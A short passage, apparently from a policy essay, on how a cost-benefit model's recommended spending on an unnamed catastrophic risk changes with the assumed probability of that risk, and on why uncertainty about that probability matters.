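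An agency that still needs a number can repeat the cost-benefit calculation with several expert estimates and show how the recommended policy changes. In Jones's model, lowering the assumed risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent lowers optimal spending from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent of GDP. For the United States, the difference is more than $6,000 per person a year. Nobody has the evidence to say which risk is closer to the truth.
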